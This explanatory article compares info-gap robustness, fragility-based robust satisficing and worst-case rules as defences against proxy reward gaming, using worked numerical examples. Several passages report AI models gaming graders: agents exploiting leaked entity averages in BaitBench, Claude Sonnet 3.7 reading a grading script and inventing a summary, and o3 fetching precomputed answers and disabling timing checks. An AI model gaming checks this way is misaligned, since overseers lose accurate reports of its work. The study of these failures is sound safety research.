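# Robust satisficing and info-gap decision theory as guards against the gaming of proxy rewards

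## Proxy rewards and the rules for choosing under uncertainty

Robust satisficing is a rule for making decisions with unreliable estimates. The decision-maker sets a good-enough level of performance, then picks the option that still reaches it under the widest range of errors in the estimates. The rule is the core of info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for problems where nobody has trustworthy probabilities. In AI safety, it is a possible guard against reward hacking, also known as proxy gaming. This is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score on the measure its developers wrote down but serves them badly. A more familiar guard is to prepare for the worst case.

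### Proxy reward and true reward

A *policy*, written π, is a rule, possibly random, for how a system acts in each situation. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation. The *expected return* of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

J(π; R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s is the situation and a is the action at each step. For a chatbot that answers one question, the sum has a single term, so the return is the average score of its answers.

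The *true reward* R* scores behaviour as the designers would want it scored, but nobody observes it. The *proxy reward* R̂ is the function that somebody writes down, learns from data or optimises. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference R* − R̂ on a given output the proxy gap. They attribute it to compression, since goals such as truthfulness, safety and the right tone are reduced to one number.

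In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, that number comes from a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Training then maximises

E[ R̂ ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the *reference policy*, a known and trusted way of behaving, such as the chatbot as it stood before this stage of training. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's answers have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of moving.

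In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that wants good research and counts publications as a proxy for it. At first this helps. But the staff have limited time and the count doesn't measure significance or originality, so they begin to publish many variations of the same paper, and the research gets worse even as the number of publications keeps rising.

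Language models do much the same with data. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures both the proxy and something close to the true result. An agent (a language model that runs code and works in steps) receives a table of data and a public test set, and is told to get the best public score it can. The agent never sees a second, hidden test set. In one of the three tasks, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is a learnable signal from 50 features plus an offset specific to that entity. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up the entity's average instead of predicting the number, which lowers the public error towards the noise level. The look-up doesn't help on the hidden test because the entities there are new.

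Across seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two AI judges classed 57.1% of all runs and 82.5% of runs on the look-up task as reward hacking. On the two tasks that ask for a number, the error on hidden data exceeded the public error by a median of 1.005 in the hacked runs and 0.012 in the others. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this difference shows that their labels are consistent with those scores but does not independently confirm the labels. A rule in the prompt against this specific kind of shortcut lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

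Estimates of how often current models behave this way differ considerably between evaluators. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task and found overall rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the startup Gray Swan found rates of 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.8% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, and double-digit rates for several other developers' models. Rates also varied widely by task within CheatBench, where Opus 5.5 scored zero in five categories and 62% in mathematical research.

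### Why maximising a proxy selects its errors

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the explanation is statistical. A policy's proxy score can be written as its true value plus an error, so a search for the highest score favours policies with large positive errors as well as those with high true values. Even if the errors average zero over all the policies, the error on the chosen policy is positive on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this result the optimiser's curse in 2006.

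Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 0, and each score is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The highest score is +1 unless all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The highest score therefore overstates the chosen policy's value by 0.998 on average.

That result is disappointing but not harmful, because the ten policies were equally good. Harm requires errors that are large compared with the real differences between policies. Suppose an honest policy is worth 1 and its score is exact. The rival policies are worth 0, but each has a 1% chance of hitting a flaw in the scoring that adds 2 to its score. With ten rivals, a maximiser picks a worthless policy 9.6% of the time. Widening the search to 500 rivals raises this to 99.3%, even though the scoring is no worse.

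Results from real training are consistent with this account, though they don't test it in isolation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. In one test, a model has to summarise an article, but the file is empty and the grader checks little more than the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script and invented a summary. Some of the increase in gaming may reflect greater competence, because the less trained models had more trouble getting far enough in the harder tests to cheat.

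Misunderstanding does not always explain reward gaming either. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a case involving OpenAI's o3. Asked to write fast code, o3 wrote a program that fetched the answer the grader had already computed and disabled part of the timing, so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. When METR then asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten.

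### When maximising a proxy does harm

The optimiser's curse arises only when errors vary from option to option. Neth studies a case in which the proxy leaves something out but has no random error, using a model from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020). A state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility (Neth's term for what the AI literature calls reward) depends on all the features and the proxy on only some of them. Every feature requires resources, which are limited.

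Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest value there. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to spend on a feature that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been its maximum.

Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, with true utility 6.64. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3) and an optimiser increases x. The intermediate rows below show one possible path, derived from the constraint.

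| State | Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | True utility x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some beauty traded away | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| More traded away | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy works well for the first step but very badly at the end, where the last quarter-point gain in happiness lowers true utility by 1.75 points.

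Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition for when to expect this, called Compactness: for any level of true utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Neth finds this too weak, because the damage it guarantees depends on how far the omitted features can fall. If the example starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, maximising the proxy still raises true utility to 4.25. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can fail for those functions too.

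Neth offers two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state that maximises true utility, some omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

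Actual Balance holds for the start at (3, 3), where the world already has 6 and a world without beauty reaches at most 4.25, but not for the start at (2, 2). The condition nearly assumes its conclusion, since the feature goes to zero under the theorem and the condition adds that zero is a disaster. But it does raise the right practical question, which is whether the proxy leaves out anything that people could not bear to lose entirely. The result also covers only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the damage starts.

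Neth's most workable remedy is to optimise until things get worse and then stop. This requires someone to recognise when things are getting worse, which Neth admits is hard when nobody can measure true utility. The rules of decision theory instead require a set of candidate rewards, any of which might be the true one.

### Four rules on one table

Suppose designers must choose between a plain policy that scores 5 on the proxy and another that scores 10. The higher score may mean that the second policy is excellent or that it exploits a flaw in the proxy. The designers consider two possible true rewards: R₁, under which the proxy is accurate, and R₂, under which it is flawed. The returns are invented for illustration.

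| | R₁: proxy accurate | R₂: proxy flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 5 | 4 |
| Top-scoring policy | 10 | 2 |

Expected-utility maximisation, the standard rule, needs a probability p for each possible reward. Abraham Wald's maximin and Leonard Savage's minimax regret need only the *error set* U, the true rewards that count as possible. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that reaches an *acceptable level*, τ, as people do when they cannot find the best one.

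| Rule | In words | Formula | Choice here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Best on average | maximise Σ p(R) · J(π; R) | Top scorer if p(R₁) > 2/7 |
| Maximin | Best worst case | maximise min over R in U of J(π; R) | Plain (4 against 2) |
| Minimax regret | Smallest shortfall from the best policy in hindsight | minimise max over R in U of [max over π′ of J(π′; R) − J(π; R)] | Top scorer (2 against 5) |
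| Satisficing | Anything good enough | accept any π with J(π; R̂) ≥ τ | Either, if τ = 3 |

Each regret figure is the gap between a policy's payoff and the best payoff in the same column. The plain policy falls 5 short of the top scorer if the proxy is accurate, and the top scorer falls 2 short of the plain policy if the proxy is flawed. A system that may randomise can cut its largest expected regret from 2 to 10/7 by playing the plain policy with probability 2/7. Randomising does not improve the maximin result here.

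So the two rules that guard against error without using probabilities disagree about the suspicious policy. Satisficing in Simon's sense gives no protection, because both policies' proxy scores meet the threshold of τ = 3 and the rule lets the system choose the one that may exploit a flaw in the proxy.

Robust satisficing keeps the acceptable level but lets the error set grow, from the proxy alone to true rewards further and further from it. It prefers the policy that meets the acceptable level across the largest error set. The size of the set is the *horizon of uncertainty*, α. In the example, let the smallest set contain only R₁ and the next one both rewards. If the designers require 3, the plain policy still meets that level when the proxy is flawed but the top scorer does not, so the rule picks the plain policy, as maximin does. If they require 6, the plain policy falls short even when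 the proxy is accurate, so the rule picks the top scorer.

It is therefore not obvious from the definitions whether a system that seeks only an acceptable outcome, under the widest possible error, leaves less room for gaming than one that follows a worst-case rule. The happiness example gives some reason for hope, since most of the damage came with the last small gain in proxy score, which a modest target would not require. But a target can also be set too high, and in the payoff table this led to the suspicious policy. Few published works test the question directly on reward hacking, so much of the comparison has to be worked out from the definitions, starting with how far a proxy can be wrong before a given policy drops below its target.

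## The info-gap robustness of a policy

Info-gap theory grew out of work on mechanical reliability, where an engineer has an estimate of a load or a material property but little idea how wrong it is. Ben-Haim's short history of the theory, *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, gives the central question as how wrong the data and models can be while the design still gives an adequate result. This question applies to a proxy reward almost as well as to a bridge.

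*Info-Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2006; first published in 2001) defines an info-gap as the difference between what someone knows and what they would need to know to decide well. With a proxy reward, the designers know R̂ and need R*. Ben-Haim's list of writings, *Foundations and Philosophy*, includes later books on economics (2010) and innovation (*Dilemmas of Wonderland*, 2018). *Dilemmas of robustness, opportuneness and informativeness* (Ben-Haim, 2026) applies the theory to intelligence analysis.

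*Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) divides an info-gap analysis into three parts: a model of the uncertainty, a model of the system that turns a decision into an outcome, and a performance requirement. Here, the uncertainty model is a family of error sets around the proxy, the system model is the formula for the expected return J(π; R), and the performance requirement is the acceptable level τ.

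### Error sets of every size

The designers start with the proxy R̂ and a judgement of where it is least trustworthy. They express this judgement as an error weight w(s, a) for each situation s and action a. A grader that checks only the format of a summary, for example, deserves a larger weight than one that compares the summary with the article. The error set at horizon α then contains every reward function that strays from the proxy by no more than α times the weight:

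U(α) = { R : |R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)| ≤ α · w(s, a) for every s and a }

Ben-Haim calls such a family an info-gap model. *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) gives two properties that all info-gap models share. The sets are nested, so a larger α admits everything that a smaller α admits, and at α = 0 the set contains only the estimate, here the proxy. Many info-gap models, including this one, also grow in proportion to α, so doubling α doubles the largest error at every point.

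The family has no largest member, because nobody knows which reward function in a given set is the true one, or how large the set would have to be to include it. Standard reward-robust reinforcement learning fixes the size before training starts. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) defines the error set by a chosen discrepancy budget ε around a base reward, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return within that budget. An info-gap analysis leaves α open and works out how large it can get before each policy fails.

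The worst return in U(α) takes one line to find. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it (later rewards count for less, because of γ). The sum is lowest when every reward sits at the bottom of its range:

lowest return in U(α) = J(π; R̂) − α · W(π), where W(π) = J(π; w)

W(π) is the return the policy would earn if the error weights were the rewards. It is large for a policy that spends its time where the proxy is least reliable.

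Error sets of other shapes give the same formula with a different W. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) covers errors that lie inside a ball, where the designers limit the overall size of the error in each situation rather than the error on each action. The loss is then the ball's radius times a norm (a measure of length) of the policy's action probabilities. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) puts a single ball around the whole reward function, so a policy loses more if it spreads its visits less evenly over situations and actions.

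With ordinary Euclidean length, a policy that spends all its time on one action in one situation has ten times the weight of a policy that spreads its time evenly over 100 situation-action pairs. This gives some reason to expect large weights for hacks that repeat one lucrative action, but an honest policy that repeats one action would have the same weight.

### From error sets to a robustness curve

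The robustness of a policy is the largest α at which its lowest return still reaches τ:

α̂(π, τ) = max { α : min over R in U(α) of J(π; R) ≥ τ }

Substituting the lowest return from above gives

α̂(π, τ) = [ J(π; R̂) − τ ] / W(π)

or zero if the policy misses τ even on the proxy. The top of the fraction is the policy's margin over the target, and the bottom converts that margin into units of error. Robust satisficing ranks policies by this number.

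*Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2000) derives the same kind of fraction for a manufacturer with uncertain costs, and *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) does so for an investor with uncertain asset values. The investor's problem is very close to the designers' because a portfolio's worth is the sum of each asset's uncertain value times the amount held, just as a return is the sum of each uncertain reward times how often the policy collects it.

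Plotting α̂ against τ gives the policy's robustness curve. It has two general properties, which Ben-Haim calls trade off and zeroing.

Trade off means that robustness falls as the target rises. Ben-Haim proved that the fall is strict wherever robustness is positive, provided that small changes in the uncertain quantity produce only small changes in the outcome. The slope of the curve determines how far the target must fall for each unit of robustness gained, which is W(π) points in the formula above. If a policy depends heavily on doubtful rewards, even a small gain in robustness therefore requires a much lower target.

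Zeroing means that a policy has no robustness for the return that the proxy predicts. If the proxy predicts 20, the smallest adverse error breaks a guarantee of 20. Ben-Haim concludes that a model's predictions are not a good basis for design decisions. That is a little too strong, since the predicted return is still part of the formula and determines the ranking of two policies with the same weight.

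Errors can also be favourable. A policy's opportuneness is the smallest α at which it could reach some windfall level r_w, well above τ. For the error sets here it equals [r_w − J(π; R̂)] / W(π). A smaller value is better, so a large weight W(π) now counts in a policy's favour. Ben-Haim expects most decision-makers to rank options by robustness and use opportuneness for fine-tuning. Designers who are worried about proxy gaming have good reason to ignore opportuneness, because the possibility that a suspicious score is too low is not a reason to trust it.

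### The case for good enough

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends robust satisficing as a standard for how people ought to decide when they cannot put meaningful probabilities on what might go wrong. Its main example is a student with offers from half a dozen colleges. In the textbook method, the student uses a spreadsheet to list what matters, such as location, the music department and field biology, gives each item a weight, scores each college on every item and adds up the weighted scores. But the scores are guesses, and so are the weights, since a seventeen-year-old's priorities may change. Even with correct scores and weights, the student can't know how life at the college will feel or whether the roommate will be tolerable. Assigning probabilities to these uncertainties only adds more guesses.

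They suggest that the student answer two different questions: what outcome would be good enough, and which college would produce it under the widest range of possible futures. They treat retirement savings the same way. Someone who wants $1 million at retirement can look for the strategy that reaches that amount under the widest range of conditions, which may be very different from the strategy with the highest estimated return.

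Simon defended satisficing because limited minds cannot compute the best option. Schwartz and colleagues defend it because information is limited, so in their view even an ideal reasoner should satisfice. More computing power removes Simon's reason but not theirs. An AI system that can search through millions of policies still doesn't know the true reward. With a flawed proxy, a wider search can make matters worse, as it did when one honest policy was compared with 500 worthless ones instead of ten.

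They also make a more modest argument that works even where probabilities exist. Excellent colleges are often so close in quality that no estimate can rank them, yet they may differ a good deal in how well they would turn out if things went wrong. Choosing the most robust of several near-equals sacrifices almost nothing. The same is true of policies with nearly equal proxy scores, and this is the easiest part of the case to accept.

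Info-gap theory needs no probability distribution, but its error weights contain judgements that look a lot like rough probabilities. Calling Brown more robust than Swarthmore for a future biologist seems to require an opinion about how likely the professors are to leave. Schwartz and colleagues reply that it is enough to count departures, and that Brown is more robust if more of its biologists could leave before the programme became unacceptable. That works as long as a departure is the same sort of event at both colleges. If half of Brown's biologists were close to retirement, the bare count would mislead, and the student would want to give departures from Brown a larger weight. The larger weight seems to express only that those departures are more likely.

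A critic might instead add robustness to the utility function as one more good and maximise the total. Schwartz and colleagues answer that the enlarged function also rests on estimates, so the decision-maker should set an acceptable level for it and ask how wrong those estimates can be before its value falls below that level. They would do this only once, which requires a judgement about what is known and what is not. The same reply applies to AI training, because adding a risk penalty to a proxy reward produces another proxy.

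Their argument does not supply a target, though. The saver has a sum in mind and an engineer has a specification, but a chatbot's reward scale has no built-in target, and the choice of target matters a great deal.

### Three options and three targets

The following example applies Ben-Haim's formula to made-up numbers and is not a published result. Suppose the designers can deploy one of three policies, A, B and C, which score 5, 8 and 20 on the proxy. C's score is so far above the others that the designers suspect a hack, so they give C an error weight of 10, compared with 2 for B and 1 for A.

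| Policy | Lowest return at horizon α | Robustness if τ = 1 | Robustness if τ = 3 | Robustness if τ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 − α | **4** | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 − 2α | 3.5 | **2.5** | 1 |
| C | 20 − 10α | 1.9 | 1.7 | **1.4** |

Each entry is the score minus the target, divided by the weight. For C and τ = 6, it is (20 − 6)/10 = 1.4. The most robust policy, shown in bold, is A for a target of 1, B for a target of 3, and C, the suspected hack, for a target of 6.

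A graph makes the pattern clear. Put α on the horizontal axis and the lowest return on the vertical axis, so that each policy is a straight line sloping down. C's line starts at 20, far above the others, and falls so steeply that it reaches zero at α = 2. B's line starts at 8 and reaches zero at α = 4. A's line starts at only 5 but falls so slowly that it lasts until α = 5. The lines for B and C cross at α = 1.5, where both policies guarantee 5, and those for A and B cross at α = 3, where both guarantee 2. (A and C also cross, at α = 1.67, but B is above them both there.)

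The rule picks the policy whose line is furthest to the right at the height of the target. This is A for targets below 2, B for targets between 2 and 5, and C for targets from 5 up to 20. C wins at τ = 6 even though its weight of 10 already accounts for the designers' suspicion. At that target, A fails even if the proxy is perfect, B has 2 points to spare, and C has 14. C's margin is seven times B's, while its weight is only five times B's. A high target therefore makes the rule choose the hack, because only a policy with an inflated score appears to have any margin above it.

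Ben-Haim proved a general condition for such crossings. When the worst case changes in proportion to α, two robustness curves cross at a positive robustness exactly when the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. A suspected hack has both of these properties almost by definition.

Ben-Haim gives an engineering example with the same structure. A designer has to drill a hole in a metal plate and wants as little stress as possible around its edge. Leaving the hole unpolished gives a predicted stress concentration of 2.0, but manufacturing blemishes make the true figure very uncertain. Polishing removes the blemishes but makes the hole slightly off-circular, which gives a predicted figure of 2.9. The robustness curves cross at 3.3, so a designer who needs a lower figure than that should leave the hole unpolished, and one who can accept a higher figure should polish it.

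This is sensible advice for the plate, because if only the riskier design has much chance of meeting the specification, the designer may as well try it. But a search for high proxy scores, unlike the choice of plate designs, favors options that the measure overrates. The rule starts from C's 20 and B's 8, and C's 20 is more likely to be inflated.

The same problem limits Ben-Haim's result that the most robust option can also be the one most likely to reach the target, even when nobody knows the probabilities. The result holds if the error in each option's score, divided by that option's weight, follows the same distribution for every option. Under that condition, C would be the option most likely to reach 6. The condition is unlikely to hold when only some scores are hacked, because a hacked score errs upwards, while errors in an unhacked score can go either way.

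### How the weights and the scale affect the choice

The ranking in this example depends on C's weight of 10. If the designers had been less suspicious and given C a weight of 4, its robustness would have been 4.75, 4.25 and 3.5 for the three targets, and C would have ranked first for all of them. C fails to rank first at τ = 1 only if its weight is above 4.75, and at τ = 3 only if its weight is above 6.8. So a modest target protects designers only if they already have a fairly good idea of which scores to distrust.

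Ben-Haim treats the target as a free parameter that the decision-maker revises after looking at the curves. This can help, because the best available robustness in the example drops from 4 to 2.5 to 1.4 as the target rises, and designers who notice the drop might settle for a lower target. But C's curve is so flat that it could encourage them to raise the target instead. Raising it from 6 to 16 reduces C's robustness by only one unit, while A loses that much when the target rises by just one point. Ben-Haim remarks of a similarly flat curve that someone who will accept such low robustness might as well "go to the limit". With a suspected hack, that would mean setting higher and higher targets for the score that deserves the least trust.

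The target also has to be an absolute level. *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020) considers a choice between two lotteries with known odds but uncertain utilities for the prizes, which is much like choosing between two policies with uncertain rewards. The robust satisficer there always agrees with the expected-utility maximiser, because Ben-Haim places the requirement on the difference between the lotteries. Both choices then have the same error weight, so their robustness curves are parallel and the option with the better estimate is more robust at any target. If the designers asked only that the chosen policy do at least as well as its rival, C would beat B in the same way. C is guaranteed to meet that requirement up to α = 1, where its worst return and B's best are both 10, whereas B fails it even at α = 0.

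An absolute level needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and reward functions often lack one. Liu and colleagues build their method on the fact that many reward functions rank all policies identically, because some changes to a reward add the same constant to every policy's return. Adding a constant doesn't affect a maximiser's choice, but it can change a satisficer's. If every score in the example rose by 5 and the target stayed at 6, the rule would select A instead of C. Reward models fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers have this ambiguity, since adding 5 to every score changes no comparison. Before setting a level, the designers would have to tie the scale to something they understand, such as the return of the reference policy.

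Randomising between the policies doesn't increase robustness here. A mixture's score and weight are both averages, so its robustness can't exceed that of the most robust policy in it. Randomising does help if the errors lie in a ball, because the three policies then can't all be at their worst together. The most robust mixture for τ = 3 then has a robustness of 3.6 instead of 2.5. It uses A 58% of the time, B 37% and the suspected hack, C, 5%, even at this modest target.

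Finally, robustness does not measure how badly a policy fails once the error exceeds the limit. At τ = 6, B can miss the target once α exceeds 1 and C once α exceeds 1.4, so C ranks higher. But at α = 2 the lowest return is 4 for B and 0 for C. A related measure, fragility, is based on how fast the guaranteed return falls below the target as the error grows.

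## Minimising the shortfall from a target

Robustness is the size of error at which a policy first misses its target. Fragility measures how quickly the policy's guaranteed return falls below the target as the error grows. The idea comes from operations research, where planners choose stock levels, delivery routes and investments using limited data.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, consider a planner who plans a week ahead using a year of records, which gives at most 52 weekly samples. Because of the optimiser's curse, the plan that looks cheapest on those samples will usually cost more in practice than they predict. The planner instead names an acceptable cost, somewhat above the lowest cost that the data predict. The rule then chooses the plan whose overrun beyond that acceptable cost grows most slowly as actual conditions differ more from the data.

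### From costs to rewards

Their formula limits expected costs under different probability distributions. The version below, derived from it, replaces costs with returns and distributions with reward functions:

minimise k ≥ 0, over all policies π, such that J(π; R) ≥ τ − k · d(R, R̂) for every reward function R

Here d(R, R̂), the distance between a possible true reward R and the proxy R̂, is the smallest α whose error set U(α) contains R. The fragility of a policy is the smallest k for which the inequality holds. With a fragility of 2, for example, an error of 1.5 can push the return at most 3 points below the target.

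At R = R̂ the distance is zero, so the inequality requires the proxy's prediction to reach τ. When R differs from R̂, the policy may fall short of τ in proportion to the error. The inequality covers errors of every size, so the designers don't have to choose the size of an error set.

Long and colleagues argue that managers can set a target more easily than a radius, because an acceptable cost is meaningful to them, unlike a distance between distributions. They suggest setting the target as a percentage of the best predicted result. This is risky with a proxy reward. In the example of policies A, B and C, the suspected hack, C, has the best predicted result at 20 points, so any target above 40% of that would rule out both A and B.

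### The properties of a fragility measure

Long and colleagues justify the measure by five properties. These properties apply to a policy's shortfall, which is the target minus the return, so it is negative when the policy beats the target.

- Monotonicity: a policy that falls short by at least as much as another in every case is at least as fragile.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every shortfall doubles the fragility.
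- Subadditivity: the fragility of two shortfalls added together is no greater than the sum of their separate fragilities.
- Pro-robustness: a policy that never misses the target has a fragility of zero.
- Anti-fragility: a policy that misses the target even on the estimate has infinite fragility.

They prove that every measure with the form of the formula above has these five properties. Under some technical conditions, any measure with the five properties also has this form for some choice of distance.

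The five properties do not determine which distance to use. A designer can accept all of them and still measure the proxy's errors on a scale that gives almost no weight to the errors a hack exploits.

### Why a high proxy score earns no credit

With known transitions, a policy's return is linear in the reward function, a fact that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses throughout its treatment of uncertain rewards. This is why the lowest return at horizon α was J(π; R̂) − α · W(π), where W(π) is the policy's sensitivity to error. Putting this into the definition of fragility gives

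k ≥ W(π) − [ J(π; R̂) − τ ] / α for every α > 0

As α grows, the margin over the target is divided by a larger and larger number, so that term shrinks to zero. A policy that reaches the target on the proxy therefore has a fragility of W(π). Any other policy has infinite fragility.

So info-gap robustness divides the margin by the sensitivity, whereas the fragility rule minimises the sensitivity among policies that reach the target. The two rules make these choices among A, B and C, which have proxy scores of 5, 8 and 20 and sensitivities of 1, 2 and 10:

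| Target τ | Highest robustness | Lowest fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | A | A |
| Between 2 and 5 | B | A |
| Between 5 and 8 | C | B |
| Between 8 and 20 | C | C |

At τ = 6, the fragility rule picks B, because A misses the target and B has a lower sensitivity than C. Info-gap picks C because it exceeds the target by 14 points, a margin that the fragility rule does not count.

The fragility rule also requires much less from the designers. Info-gap ranks B above C at this target only if they give C an error weight above 14, whereas the fragility rule does so whenever C's weight exceeds B's weight of 2. To choose between single policies with the fragility rule, the designers only have to rank them by how much they distrust the scores.

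They still need that ranking. If every situation and action has the same error weight, all policies in an endless task have the same sensitivity. Neither rule then resists gaming, because the fragility rule accepts any policy that reaches τ, which is satisficing in Simon's sense, and info-gap picks the policy with the highest proxy score.

Limiting the possible error would also make a high proxy score count somewhat in a policy's favour again. If no true reward can lie further than D from the proxy, the fragility of a policy that reaches the target is W(π) − [J(π; R̂) − τ]/D, or zero if that is negative. At τ = 6, B is still less fragile than C if D exceeds 1.5, but C is less fragile if D is between 1 and 1.5. Favouring C in that range is reasonable if the designers know that the error is so small, because C's guaranteed return is then at least as high as B's.

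### Mixing policies

A system that is allowed to randomise can lower its fragility further. At τ = 6, playing A two-thirds of the time and B one-third gives a predicted return of exactly 6 and a sensitivity of 1.33, compared with 2 for B alone. The mixture can rely mostly on A even though A alone falls short of the target.

The benefit is larger if the errors lie in a ball and affect the three policies separately. The least fragile mixture for τ = 6 has a fragility of 0.90 and uses A 74% of the time, B 24% and C 2%. The most robust mixture for the same target leaves out A and uses B 78% of the time and C 22%.

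Long and colleagues find the same preference for spreading in investment. One version of their portfolio problem minimises the largest single holding, subject to a target return and a limit on risk. An equal split among all the assets is the solution if it meets both requirements. They tested the rule on ten simulated stocks with 30 samples of past returns. The portfolio with the best return on those samples had an average loss of 0.25 in its worst 5% of outcomes on new data, although the limit was 0.10. For the same average return, the robust satisficing portfolios often had smaller losses in bad outcomes than portfolios optimised for the worst case.

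Spreading money over ten stocks is sensible because each is a plausible investment. But most actions open to an AI system are useless or harmful, so spreading its choices evenly over them would be close to random behaviour. Quantilizers avoid this by sampling only from actions that a trusted reference policy already takes.

Mixing also exposes a weakness in the fragility rule. The least fragile mixture of A and B has a predicted value of exactly 6, so its info-gap robustness is zero because even the smallest adverse error takes it below the target.

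### Between radius and slope

*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) places the two rules in one family. It studies a learner whose chosen action an adversary can shift, and requires the result to stay above τ − (k · d)ᵖ, where d is the size of the shift. With p = 1 this is the fragility rule. As p grows, the guarantee stays closer to τ for small shifts and gets weaker for large ones. In the limit, the rule maximises the radius within which the target is still met.

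Applied to rewards, their formula shows how much credit each version gives for a high score. Minimising k amounts to minimising

W(π) / [ J(π; R̂) − τ ]^(1 − 1/p)

With p = 1, the exponent is zero and the margin has no effect. With p = 2, the rule uses the square root of the margin, and for very large p it uses the full margin, as info-gap does. In the example with τ = 6, B beats C for every p up to about 5.8. Any p above 1 also requires some margin, because a policy that only just reaches the target then has infinite fragility. With p = 2, B alone beats every mixture of the three policies, at least for errors that can affect all three at once. A moderate p keeps most of the resistance to inflated scores without choosing a policy that has no margin.

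In Saday and colleagues' experiments on an artificial test function, the radius rule consistently met the target when the attacks were weak enough for some action to withstand them, while the slope rule sometimes missed it. When the attacks were too strong for any method to keep meeting the target, the version with p = 2 had the smallest total shortfall. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a worst-case method did best when it was given the correct error size, but both satisficing rules beat it when that size was wrong.

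### Statistical guarantees

Most of the theory assumes that the estimated distribution comes from data sampled from the true one. Long and colleagues show that, if extreme data are rare enough, the probability that the true expected cost exceeds τ + k · r falls exponentially as r grows. A smaller k therefore gives a tighter guarantee for any given r.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) adds a lower limit and obtains a confidence interval for the lowest achievable loss. It also shows that the fragility of the best decision never exceeds the loss function's Lipschitz constant L, the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. But the paper's guarantee needs far more samples as the number of variables in the data rises. Relaxing the target only loosens the guarantee, so it can't show what a decision-maker gains by accepting a more modest target.

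Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, fix both problems. They bound the extra loss that a decision suffers when conditions change after training:

extra loss ≤ k · (size of the change) + (cost of the relaxed target) + (terms that don't depend on the target)

For ordinary training, the first term is L times the size of the change, and there is no second term. A more modest target lowers k but raises the second term, so it helps when the change is large and hurts when it is small.

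They also compare robust satisficing with worst-case optimisation when the decision-maker has partial information about a change in the data. Worst-case optimisation does better if the size of the change is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can do better if the direction is known and the decision-maker has underestimated the size by enough. Designers may often be in this second position. For example, they may know that a grader gives too much credit for neat formatting but not how much. The theorem covers changes in data, not errors in a reward, so it is only suggestive here.

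None of these results bounds how far a proxy can be from the true reward. More data reduce sampling error, but a department that wants to measure originality doesn't get closer to doing so by counting more publications.

### Robust satisficing in sequential decisions

*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The paper assumes the rewards are known but the transition probabilities p, which determine where each action leads, are known only through an estimate p̂.

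Their method chooses a plan u(s, a) for how often the agent will take each action in each situation, with later visits discounted. The plan minimises Σ kₛ, one k for each situation s, subject to two conditions:

planned visits to s − visits to s that the plan would produce under p ≤ kₛ · ℓ(p, p̂), for every s and every p

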